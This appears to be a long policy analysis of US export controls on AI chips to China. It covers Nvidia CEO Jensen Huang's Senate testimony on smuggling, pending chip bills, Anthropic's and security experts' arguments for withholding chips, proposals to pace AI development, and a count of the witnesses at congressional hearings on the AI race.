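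The chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, referred to "troubling reports" that chips had gone to Chinese-owned companies, and described Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Remote access is a separate problem from smuggling, because the chips never enter China. Warren went further, accusing Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and of having "repeatedly lied" to justify his sales to China.

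Much of this remains allegation. Three of the seven Southeast Asian companies on the Commerce Department's blacklist have Megaspeed in their names. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the Justice Department is also conducting a criminal inquiry into possible export violations connected with Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies the allegations. The blacklisting is an official action, but it does not establish what Nvidia knew.

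On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). According to CBS News, when Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, he answered, "Not that I recall", and said he knew of no request from law enforcement to preserve or hand over records. The official's statement helps Huang, but perhaps less than it seems to if investigators have not yet questioned him.

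Huang conceded that smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", he told Scott. But he placed the problem further down the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to manufacturers that build them into systems for data centres and cloud providers, and Huang said he had "great confidence" that these direct customers did not send the chips to China. When Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, pressed him about companies that rent out computing power, Huang said that knowing the end users was hard because "they're not my customers".

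That answer works less well for Megaspeed. Huang disclosed that Megaspeed had impeded Nvidia's attempts to inspect shipments, and that Nvidia's general counsel had then put it on a list of companies Nvidia would no longer sell to (Bourg, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Grilled By Senators From Both Parties*). So Nvidia could cut off this buyer and eventually did.

Huang's denials to the Senate were narrower than those he had made two days earlier, when he gave two House committees a written statement and then answered their questions in private for more than eleven hours. Hanson compared the two written statements. In the House version, Huang denied that Megaspeed had diverted any chips to China, "to the best of my knowledge". In the Senate version (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*), he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". Proof of diversion would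 contradict the House denial, but the Senate denial could still be true because it describes only what Huang believed.

He also removed a sentence saying he believed Nvidia had complied with all export control laws. He still maintained at the hearing that it had, as did the company in a statement afterwards. Both documents include the denial that matters most legally, that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China.

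On Thursday Huang also left out the two warnings closest to Nvidia's commercial argument. He had told the House on Tuesday that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market and that America must not repeat its mistake with 5G. On Thursday he told the committee that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". This is hard to square with his record, because he had spent at least a year telling officials and reporters how chip sales would affect the contest between America and China.

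Huang still made the policy request. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked why he supported selling certain chips to China when he acknowledged the threat it posed. He replied that older generations of American technology should be able to compete abroad if the government allowed it. Britt called this "totally unacceptable". Huang had left out the Huawei argument, the best reason for his position, so senators heard mostly that an American company wanted to make a sale.

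Both sides still claimed to be trying to win. Huang wrote that "America must win the global AI competition", and the first principle he listed was that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology. Scott said that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", but he rejected Nvidia's measure of winning, adding that the race "is not simply about market share". Warren relied on the race argument much less. She wanted to restrain AI development generally, and said that even people who disagreed with her about that did not want the Chinese military using American AI.

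The committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he fails to appear on December 17. Warren is due to become the committee's chair in the new Congress.

### Who gets the chips first

The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 bill, is a fairly clean test of whether companies' positions follow their interests, because it would have helped companies that buy AI chips and hurt those that sell them. It would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before selling advanced chips to China and other countries under arms embargoes, and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). Its lead sponsor, Indiana Republican Jim Banks, called it "simply an American first amendment".

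If companies' positions follow their interests, chip sellers should have opposed the bill and chip buyers should have backed it. Most of the known positions come from a Wall Street Journal report, which Business Recorder carried in *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports* (2025).

| Company | Main interest | Expected position | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
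| Nvidia | Sells AI chips | Oppose | Opposed |
| AMD | Sells AI chips | Oppose | Unclear |
| Amazon | Buys chips, also designs its own | Support | Supported |
| Microsoft | Buys chips, also designs its own | Support | Supported |
| Anthropic | Uses large amounts of compute | Support | Supported |
| Meta | Buys chips | Support | None taken |
| Google | Buys chips, relies heavily on its own | Weak support | None taken |

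Every company with a known position took the one you would expect from its interests. Google's silence also fits its interests, since it makes many of the chips it needs. Meta's silence is harder to explain, because it was buying Nvidia chips in enormous numbers.

Besides supply, the buyers wanted easier exports for themselves. investingLive (2025) reported that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favoured a clause letting "trusted entities" export chips without government licences. Cloud companies need to send chips to their own data centres abroad, and Brad Smith of Microsoft had asked the Senate that May to scrap numerical caps on such exports. With that clause, the bill would have made exporting harder for Nvidia but easier for Microsoft, despite its American-first label.

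The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions* reported that Nvidia said the bill would interfere needlessly with the market, and that some officials thought it redundant because the Commerce Department could already enforce export controls. Not all opponents had a stake in chip sales. A commentary from Brookings, a think tank, argued that the bill would weaken America's lead and recommended more clean power, skilled immigration and innovation instead.

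The underlying dispute was whether sales to China leave fewer chips for Americans. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, told Congress in a letter that they do, and that American buyers should come first. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, sales to China almost necessarily leave fewer for Americans. But then the bill would cost Nvidia little, because it could sell the same chips to Americans. Nvidia's opposition suggests that it either had chips to spare or wanted to keep a foothold in China, and perhaps also to keep Congress from interfering in its choice of customers.

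Huang has since adopted much of the bill's aim. In his December 2026 statement he wrote that America should always get the most advanced chips first and be able to buy more of them than any other country. The H200 rule also contains a milder version of the bill, requiring sellers to show that American supply is sufficient. But a later administration can change the rule without asking Congress.

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 despite the industry's efforts to block it, as Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025) reported. The act was part of a package of uncontroversial amendments to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators would have backed it alone. By November 20 the White House was lobbying against it, according to Trivium China's *White House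 pushes back on chip legislation* (2025). On December 3, the day Huang was meeting Trump and the senators, news broke that negotiators had left it out of the final defence bill. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) credited Nvidia with the removal, but the White House was already opposing the act two weeks before that meeting. The act has not become law and is not among the chip bills now closest to passing.

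### The bill that is still alive

The three bills are the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. Rocco explains in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that the AI OVERWATCH Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to foreign competitors, and that the MATCH Act would stop China from getting chipmaking machines through foreign suppliers.

The Chip Security Act is meant to curb chip smuggling. One of its sponsors told the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) that it would require location checks on advanced AI chips and make companies alert the government when they detect diversion. He used the race with China to justify these requirements on industry, calling AI "the defining strategic asset of the 21st century".

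The text has become looser since then. The version filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would give the commerce secretary up to a year after enactment to require security mechanisms on exported chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, finds two weaknesses in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. On-site inspections are only one of several mechanisms the secretary may choose, and they would be "periodic", which would give a smuggler time to move the evidence. The deadlines are also longer than in the 2025 draft. Rehman suspects industry pressure but offers no proof.

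Nvidia now has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it says can help verify where its chips are. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might refuse it. That is a reason to require tracking by law, because if Nvidia alone insists on it, a reluctant customer can buy from AMD instead. A rule covering every American chipmaker would prevent that, but customers could still buy from Huawei, and the trade body's objection that foreign buyers would see tracking as a sign of American control would still apply.

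Chip buyers and sellers did not split over these bills as they had over the GAIN AI Act. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Google and OpenAI as well as Nvidia, announced a "broad consensus" that none of the three should advance in the defence bill. Anthropic left the group over that position, according to Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026). Some members may have gone along reluctantly, but the buyers' change of sides makes commercial sense. The Chip Security Act offers American buyers no extra chips and would add work for any company that ships chips to its own data centres overseas. Anthropic backed restrictions both times, which fits its interest in keeping compute from Chinese rivals and its stated security reasons for denying China chips.

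The three bills have advanced despite the GAIN AI Act's defeat. In July the Senate's managers planned to add all of them to the defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reproduced by Senator Jim Banks' office. American Compass and two other conservative groups urged House leaders to keep them in, though Semafor reported that the White House was opposed. The smuggling scandal then changed the politics. In mid-November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close a loophole in the chip controls, the first policy response to the scandal, according to Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026). On the morning of Huang's hearing, Scott endorsed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

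As of December 5, 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. Negotiators are still settling the final defence bill, and its text is due this month. They dropped the GAIN AI Act at the same stage a year ago.

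## Anthropic and security specialists: win by withholding chips

Anthropic left the industry's main trade body over the chip bills and wants Congress to restrict sales that Nvidia wants to make. Several former national security officials, now at think tanks, want the same. They agree with everyone else that America must win, but most of them mean the race to AGI, and they conclude that America should withhold chips rather than sell them.

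Anthropic and the security specialists start from China's shortage of advanced chips. Developers need chips both to train a model and to run it for users, so a country short of chips builds weaker models and serves fewer people with them. Washington has much more control over China's supply of chips than over how many engineers it trains, because American firms design the best chips and allies make both the chips and the machines that print them. They conclude that tighter controls should keep China behind, despite Nvidia's argument that controls help Huawei. Anthropic adds that a country with a lead can take more care over safety.

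### What four witnesses told Congress

In June 2025, Jack Clark gave the House Select Committee Anthropic's own measurements of DeepSeek's R1 models in an addendum to his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025). He estimated that the models were about six months behind the American frontier when they were released. In one test, the updated R1 sped up the training of another AI model by 8.5%, compared with 200% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The updated R1 also refused only four of 24 questions about biological weapons that experts had rated as concerning. Two Claude models refused 13 and 12, which means they still let through about half. Anthropic was evaluating a competitor, but the government's later estimates of the Chinese lag are close to Clark's.

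Clark asked for stricter chip controls in his spoken testimony, and he also wanted controls on some model weights, the files that contain a trained model. In his September answers to members' written questions, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), he objected to the administration's decision to license Nvidia's H20 chip for China. He said the H20's fast memory was crucial for running models, and that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered $16 billion worth of the chips in the first quarter of 2025. He also backed a $303 million budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that enforces the controls.

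Yet when Representative Moran asked at the hearing what America most needed to do to win, Clark named electricity first and compute second. In his written statement, he put the need at 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027, a request that OpenAI or Microsoft could have made.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, testified to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on December 2, 2025. He was one of the two White House officials who started planning the October 2022 controls, so he was defending his own work, though his written statement doesn't mention that role. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable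 as China's best, with output perhaps a hundred times larger. He urged the administration not to sell China chips like the H200, which Trump approved for sale there six days later.

Chhabra also challenged Nvidia's argument about the diffusion race. He argued that the American technology spreading abroad should be American models running on American chips in American data centres, and that selling chips to Chinese cloud companies would help them win customers in other countries. This is a good answer to Nvidia if Chinese firms would use the chips to serve the rest of the world. His definition of winning also includes Anthropic's products, which Nvidia's definition doesn't require.

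His most dramatic evidence is weak support for his main request. Anthropic had found that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work. No limit on chip sales would have stopped the attackers, because they were using an American model over the internet. The case better supports his proposal that Congress consider restricting access to frontier models for companies headquartered in China.

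Matt Pottinger, who had answered Huang's remark that China was "nanoseconds behind", spoke to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on January 14, 2026. In his opening statement, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, his think tank, posted as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he called the chip shortage the "central bottleneck" holding China back. He cited Lin Junyang, an Alibaba scientist who days earlier had put the chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years at no more than 20%, because of the compute gap. Pottinger also argued against the hope of making China dependent on American chips, quoting a Chinese semiconductor official who said that the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better".

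The official's remark is the stronger evidence because it states a policy. Chinese developers have a reason to complain publicly about compute, since they want more of it from Beijing. Pottinger asked Congress to reverse the H200 decision by law, close the loopholes through which China buys or rents compute, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking machines.

David Feith, a former State Department and National Security Council official now at the Hudson Institute think tank, gave the most detailed account. In *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that Huawei would make only 1 to 2% as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. He also cited an estimate that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2025, with a range of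 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of all the compute China had.

Feith also described legal gaps. Chinese companies could rent chips abroad through the cloud, and after the administration stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule in May 2025, their subsidiaries in places like Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's newest chips. He wanted the Senate to pass six bills. Three are now candidates for the defence bill. The others were the Remote Access Security Act, aimed at cloud rental; a bill against distillation; and the Chip EQUIP Act, which would keep Chinese machines out of subsidised American chip factories.

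The requests overlap a great deal until they reach the safety of American models:

| Witness | Chips | Chipmaking machines | Remote access | Safety of American models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | Tighter controls, no H20 sales | Not raised | Security safeguards at cloud companies | Permanent legal basis for CAISI, with voluntary testing |
| Chhabra | No H200 sales | Allies to match US controls | Limit Chinese companies' use of American models | Voluntary standards for testing and disclosure |
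| Pottinger | Reverse the H200 decision | Allies to match US controls | Close the rental loophole | None in his opening statement |
| Feith | AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security Acts | MATCH Act | Remote Access Security Act | None |

Feith said export controls were compatible with "light-touch" regulation at home. At least one other security witness wanted the government to do more. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the House Select Committee in April 2026 that the government should set security standards for frontier labs and fund CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026).

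Feith's figures are a problem for all four witnesses. If compute decides the race and America makes fifty or a hundred times as much of it as Huawei, China should be much further behind than six to eight months. According to The Decoder, Anthropic attributed this to smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation in a May 2026 policy paper. That may well be right, and it is a good reason to close these gaps. If so, the controls have so far produced a much smaller lead than the chip figures suggest, and a Chinese lab can make up some of the difference by copying. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an essay in the Chinese AI newsletter ChinAI, accused the company of ignoring evidence against its beliefs about China.

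### What Anthropic stands to gain

Anthropic would profit from most of what it asks for. Its models compete with cheap or free Chinese ones, and it needs the sales. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's October filing to go public, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion, against revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company has to keep paying for the compute. A Chinese competitor with more chips could take some of those customers.

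Controls may also leave more chips for Anthropic, the stake that came up when Krishnamoorthi questioned Clark. The H20 orders Clark described were worth more than a third of Nvidia's quarterly revenue at the time, so the effect could be large if Nvidia can use the same factories and memory for chips that Americans want. Anthropic's filing is more cautious. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the controls had already affected how suppliers allocate chips around the world and that further changes could alter the price of compute, which it listed as a risk.

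Anthropic's largest backers, Amazon and Google, sell compute. Amazon has invested about $8 billion and committed up to $25 billion more, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Both companies design their own AI chips, so a rule that blocks Nvidia's sales to China costs them much less than it costs Nvidia.

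Some of the company's other requests are closer to a sales pitch. Clark wanted agencies to approve whole "model families" instead of each new version, buy directly from AI labs, and give in effect every federal worker an AI assistant. He cited Claude's use across all 18 intelligence agencies as support. Chhabra predicted that shared "trusted AI" standards would naturally lead allied countries to prefer American models.

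At the June 2025 hearing, Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, mentioned that senior Anthropic staff had held influential roles at Open Philanthropy and in the Biden administration, and asked how the company managed potential conflicts of interest. Clark replied that its goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". He described no procedure for conflicts, so the question is still fair, particularly now that someone who helped write the 2022 controls represents a company that benefits from them.

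### What it has given up

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they operate. Chhabra told senators that this put national security "ahead of our near-term profit interest" and that no other frontier developer had gone as far. He gave no revenue figure, so the committee could not tell how much Anthropic had given up. The ban also has a commercial use, because Chinese customers might copy Claude by training on its answers, which the filing lists as a threat to the business. Chhabra also asked Congress to limit Chinese access across the industry, which would make Anthropic's competitors give up the same customers.

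Anthropic's quarrel with Nvidia is harder to explain by money. In November 2025 Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to Caproasia. Within weeks Chhabra asked senators to stop Nvidia from selling its H200 to China. A company thinking only of its finances would probably have kept quiet about a new investor's largest foreign opportunity. The risk to Anthropic was limited, though, because Nvidia had reason to keep a customer that needed so many chips.

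Anthropic also broke with other developers over regulation. When Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, Clark told the June hearing that a federal framework would be ideal but that, without one, "we should retain optionality to do something at the State level". He wanted developers to disclose their safety practices. That autumn the company's warnings led to open conflict with the White House. *Anthropic draws fire from White House with AI warnings* (2025) quotes Kirsten Martin of Carnegie Mellon University as saying that a large company willing to accept regulation makes the rest of the industry "look selfish".

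These positions hurt Anthropic in Washington, but the rules themselves would have added little burden, since a company that already publishes its test results can easily meet a disclosure requirement. Clark was much closer to the rest of the industry on stricter requirements. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked him whether some high-risk uses should face mandatory outside checks, Clark said it was "too early" and that the government and the companies should design the tests first, ideally within a year. He also noted in his written statement that Anthropic kept "full autonomy" over when to release a model under its testing agreement with the government. So Anthropic, like OpenAI, was asking in 2025 for a testing office with no power to block its releases.

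Anthropic, which supports export controls, became subject to them in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company suspended all customers' access until the department lifted the restrictions. Fortune, citing media reports, traces the order to researchers at Amazon, which has a stake in Anthropic. They got Fable to reveal software weaknesses and took the finding to the White House.

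Withholding chips from China would both help Anthropic's profits and address its stated fears, so its testimony on chips can't show which matters more. The two conflict over Chinese-owned customers and Nvidia, and there Anthropic chose the policy that fits its fears, at some cost. That is better evidence of sincerity than Altman or Huang has offered on China, though nobody outside the company can yet say how much the choice cost.

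### Interests without a product

Pottinger and Feith have no AI model or chip to sell, and nothing in their statements points to a financial stake in the controls. Their think tanks may have donors with such a stake, but the House form would not reveal a private donor and the Senate has no form. Their reputations are a more visible interest. Both served under Trump, whom Pottinger credited with starting the restrictions in his first term, and officials who have spent years on a policy are reluctant to conclude that it failed. Either could also hope for another government post, and Pottinger praised the president's openness to "different viewpoints". But a post was probably not the main motive for either, since both criticized current policy. Pottinger called the president's H200 approval disastrous, and Feith complained that new blacklistings of Chinese companies were heading for their lowest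 total in a decade.

Pottinger made a commercial argument on behalf of others, warning that H200 sales would help subsidised Chinese firms compete with American developers and cloud companies, putting hundreds of billions of dollars of investment at risk. Protecting that investment is in Anthropic's interest and may be in America's as well.

### Would America spend a lead on safety?

Anthropic's version of the argument needs one more step than Pottinger's or Feith's. A larger lead must give American developers more time to work on safety, and they must choose to use it that way. If their models were seven months ahead, they could take three months to fix a dangerous flaw and still be ahead, which they couldn't do with a lead of two months.

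Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked Clark at the June 2025 hearing how far getting safety right would slow America down. Clark said Anthropic had not seen a trade-off so far. People buy cars partly because of seat belts and airbags, he said, and safer AI would also enlarge the market. Thomas Mahnken, sitting beside him, answered "Absolutely" when Johnson asked whether too much safety could reduce speed. Clark's answer weakens his own side's argument, because if safety takes no extra time, nobody needs a lead to make time for it. Later in the hearing he told Khanna that the question of mandatory checks showed the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible", which concedes that there is a trade-off.

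Neither Clark nor Chhabra told Congress in 2025 that American labs should slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers had to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

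The first obstacle to slowing down is competition at home. A lab deciding whether to wait three months worries about domestic rivals, which may be only weeks behind, before it worries about China. By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company will accept evaluators inside its offices but will take the other steps to slow down only if the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. Companies will sometimes give up sales, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026 when it held Mythos back from public release because the model was too good at finding software flaws. But holding back a finished model doesn't slow work on the next one.

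Amodei's answer is a law that binds everyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) published principles for legislation in November, after Anthropic had already drafted its own bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with employee-level access, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Such a law would close the gap in the argument, but relying on it means that chip controls buy time for safety only if Congress also puts binding limits on developers. Anthropic's witnesses had asked for government testing and more disclosure alongside the controls, but not for such limits.

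The second obstacle is the length of the lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that America's lead is "nowhere near that long". Even if tighter controls tripled an average lead of seven months, it would be 21 months. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, and then a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The two mainly disagree about how long the safety work will take, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

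They are closer on chips. If negotiation failed, Lifland would also try to slow China down to gain time. The AI Futures Project argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American labs would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If so, slowing American labs by three months would shorten their lead by less than three months. Elliot Leavy takes a simpler view in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

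Beijing's reaction matters if safety requires a longer slowdown than the American lead allows. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that a meaningful pause would need the agreement of well-resourced labs in several countries, the Council on Foreign Relations reported. Clark had told members in 2025 that chip controls preserve America's "bargaining position" for setting international norms. A country that is behind may prefer a deal to spending heavily to catch up. It may also suspect that the deal is meant to keep it behind, and the state-backed Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China. Anthropic makes that suspicion easy to hold by asking Congress to deny China chips and then asking the world to slow down together.

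Any agreement would also need inspection. Clark and his colleague Marina Favaro wrote in June that labs must be able to check that rivals have slowed, so that nobody can "jump ahead in secret", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Clark had earlier told members that a well-funded Bureau of Industry and Security would help verify future agreements, presumably because it would know where the chips are. But the bureau can trace only chips that fall under American rules, so its records will cover less as China relies more on Huawei.

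## Who is invited to testify and who funds them

Committee staff chose nearly all the witnesses in the last three sections, and so determined which versions of the race members of Congress heard. Such choices have long been partly political. For *How Are Politicians Informed?* (2023), Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You assembled records of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that partisan considerations affect how much a committee turns to outsiders for information and which outsiders it picks, and that some kinds of witness supply more analysis than others. A lopsided panel on AI is therefore fairly normal, and doesn't show on its own that an industry has captured the committee.

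### Six hearings in 2023 and 2024

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* covers about 15 hours of testimony from six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held while Democrats controlled the Senate. Leach tabulated each witness's employer and the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, academia, media or government. She then went through the testimony statement by statement and grouped passages of one to six lines into themes. She was looking for industry influence from the start, guided by the political theorist Steven Lukes's idea that the powerful can shape what other people believe their interests to be.

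Leach found three beliefs that witnesses and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and what she calls "AI nationalism". The last is the belief that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. It overlaps with race framing but is broader, since a senator can want AI to respect free expression without thinking there is a race to win. She says industry witnesses presented these ideas and senators took them up.

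Leach's count of the witnesses is inconsistent. She gives 21 people in the methods section, but writes in the findings that industry representatives were "ten of sixteen participants", citing an appendix with 21 rows. She labels eight of the 21 simply as tech industry (the witnesses from OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft, and three from smaller firms). Adding the three who have the industry label alongside another one gives 11, and adding the two who have it with the word "formerly" gives 13. None of these counts matches ten of sixteen, but the first five hearings alone give ten of 17, so the figure may be left over from a draft that did not include the sixth.

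The industry share is therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on how one classifies witnesses like Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee. Both told senators at the sixth hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", what worried them about the companies. Counting them as industry makes sense in a study of where expertise comes from, but their testimony is poor evidence that the industry was getting its message across. Leach writes in her abstract that the participants "overwhelmingly" represent the technology industry, but "about half" would be closer to her own table.

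The order of Leach's examples is a bigger problem for the claim that senators got these ideas from witnesses. William Dally of Nvidia said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Leach notes that Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, used the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally testified at the third, in September. Her nationalism examples have the same problem. The clearest industry statement she quotes on China comes from Rijul Gupta, head of a deepfake-detection company, who warned the fifth hearing against "the Chinese model approach" to regulation. But Chris Coons, one of the senators who supposedly took up the idea, had complained at the first hearing that China was insisting its AI reinforce Communist Party values. Sam Altman and IBM's Christina Montgomery also testified at the first hearing, but the remarks she quotes from them on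 this theme are about innovation and small companies, not China.

Leach's evidence on benefits is better. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned both hopes without the caveat. But senators could have read the same claims in newspapers. Leach also gives representative quotations without saying how often each theme came up, so a reader can't tell whether AI nationalism came up throughout the 15 hours or only from a handful of people.

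In 2025, some chairmen made the argument before any witness spoke. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, opened an April hearing on the Chinese company DeepSeek by saying that America could not risk burdensome regulation while China raced ahead "with fewer constraints", according to Hendrix and Lennett's transcript.

### Nine hearings in 2025 and 2026

No official list identifies hearings about the AI race, so the count below selects them by title. It includes hearings held between January 2025 and December 5, 2026 whose titles mention AI together with China, the Chinese Communist Party, a race, leading or leadership. Each witness appears under the employer or organisation they mainly spoke for.

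| Hearing | Witnesses' organisations |
|---|---|
| May 2025, House Judiciary subcommittee, "Protecting Our Edge: Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race" | Invictus (company); Software and Information Industry Association (trade association); Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (university) |
| May 2025, Senate Commerce, "Winning the AI Race" | OpenAI, AMD, CoreWeave, Microsoft (companies) |
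| May 2025, House Energy and Commerce subcommittee, "AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership" | General Catalyst, an investor (company); U.S. Chamber of Commerce (trade association); R Street Institute, AI Now Institute (think tanks) |
| June 2025, House Foreign Affairs, "Export Controls and the AI Arms Race" (budget hearing) | Bureau of Industry and Security (government) |
| June 2025, House Select Committee, "Why U.S. AI Must Lead" | Anthropic (company); Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (think tank); AI Policy Network (civil society) |
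| December 2025, Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee, "Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership" | Anthropic (company); Center for Strategic and International Studies (think tank) |
| January 2026, House Foreign Affairs, "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party" | Foundation for Defense of Democracies, American Compass (think tanks); Jon Finer, former White House official (unclassified) |
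| April 2026, House Select Committee, "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" | Silverado Policy Accelerator, America First Policy Institute, Brookings (think tanks) |
| July 2026, House Foreign Affairs, "The AI Arms Race and the ICTS Office" (budget hearing) | Bureau of Industry and Security (government) |

Of the 24 appearances, nine were by witnesses from think tanks, eight from companies, two each from trade associations and government, and one each from a university and a civil society group. Finer is not in any of these categories because the committee's witness list identifies him only by his former post. Four of the eight company witnesses sat on the panel Ted Cruz assembled for Senate Commerce. In the other eight hearings, companies supplied four of 20 witnesses.

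These figures are all minimums. *Hearings*, an online tracker that draws on Congress.gov, describes its coverage as partial, and it lacks the Judiciary hearing and the Select Committee's June 2025 hearing. The Congressional Hearing Database has titles the tracker misses, but its list of *Congressional Witnesses* does not match names to hearings. The Judiciary panel in the table is therefore partly inferred from neighbouring entries. That panel and the Foreign Relations panel may each have had another witness.

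Four hearings have titles that nearly qualify:

- "DeepSeek: A Deep Dive", before a House Science subcommittee in April 2025, named a Chinese AI company but neither AI nor China. The witnesses came from three think tanks and New York University.
- The House Energy and Commerce hearing on electricity that month referred to "American Global Competitiveness". Hill Heat's *Energy, Transmission, and Computing Infrastructure Needs of AI* (2025) lists two company executives, a Columbia University fellow and Eric Schmidt, who chaired a think tank.
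- The Senate Banking hearing of June 2026 promised "American Dominance". According to the committee's notice, it heard a trade association and three think tanks.
- The same committee called its December 2026 hearing with Jensen Huang "Protecting America's AI Advantage".

Counting these raises the total to 37 appearances, including 16 from think tanks, 11 from companies, and three each from trade associations and universities. Think tanks lead under both counts, and by more under this looser one.

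A March 2026 Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on DeepSeek and the Chinese robot maker Unitree probably also belongs with the doubtful cases, but the tracker does not name its witnesses. Four other events came close but do not qualify. An April 2025 Judiciary hearing had "competition" in its title, but POPVOX's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records that an antitrust subcommittee held it, so the word probably referred to market competition. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Stealth Stealing* (2026) named China but not AI, and a June 2026 hearing before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee mentioned "U.S. Technology Leadership" but not AI. The House Oversight Committee's *Winning the Economic Competition with China* (2026) had "the AI Race" in its subtitle but was a roundtable, not a hearing.

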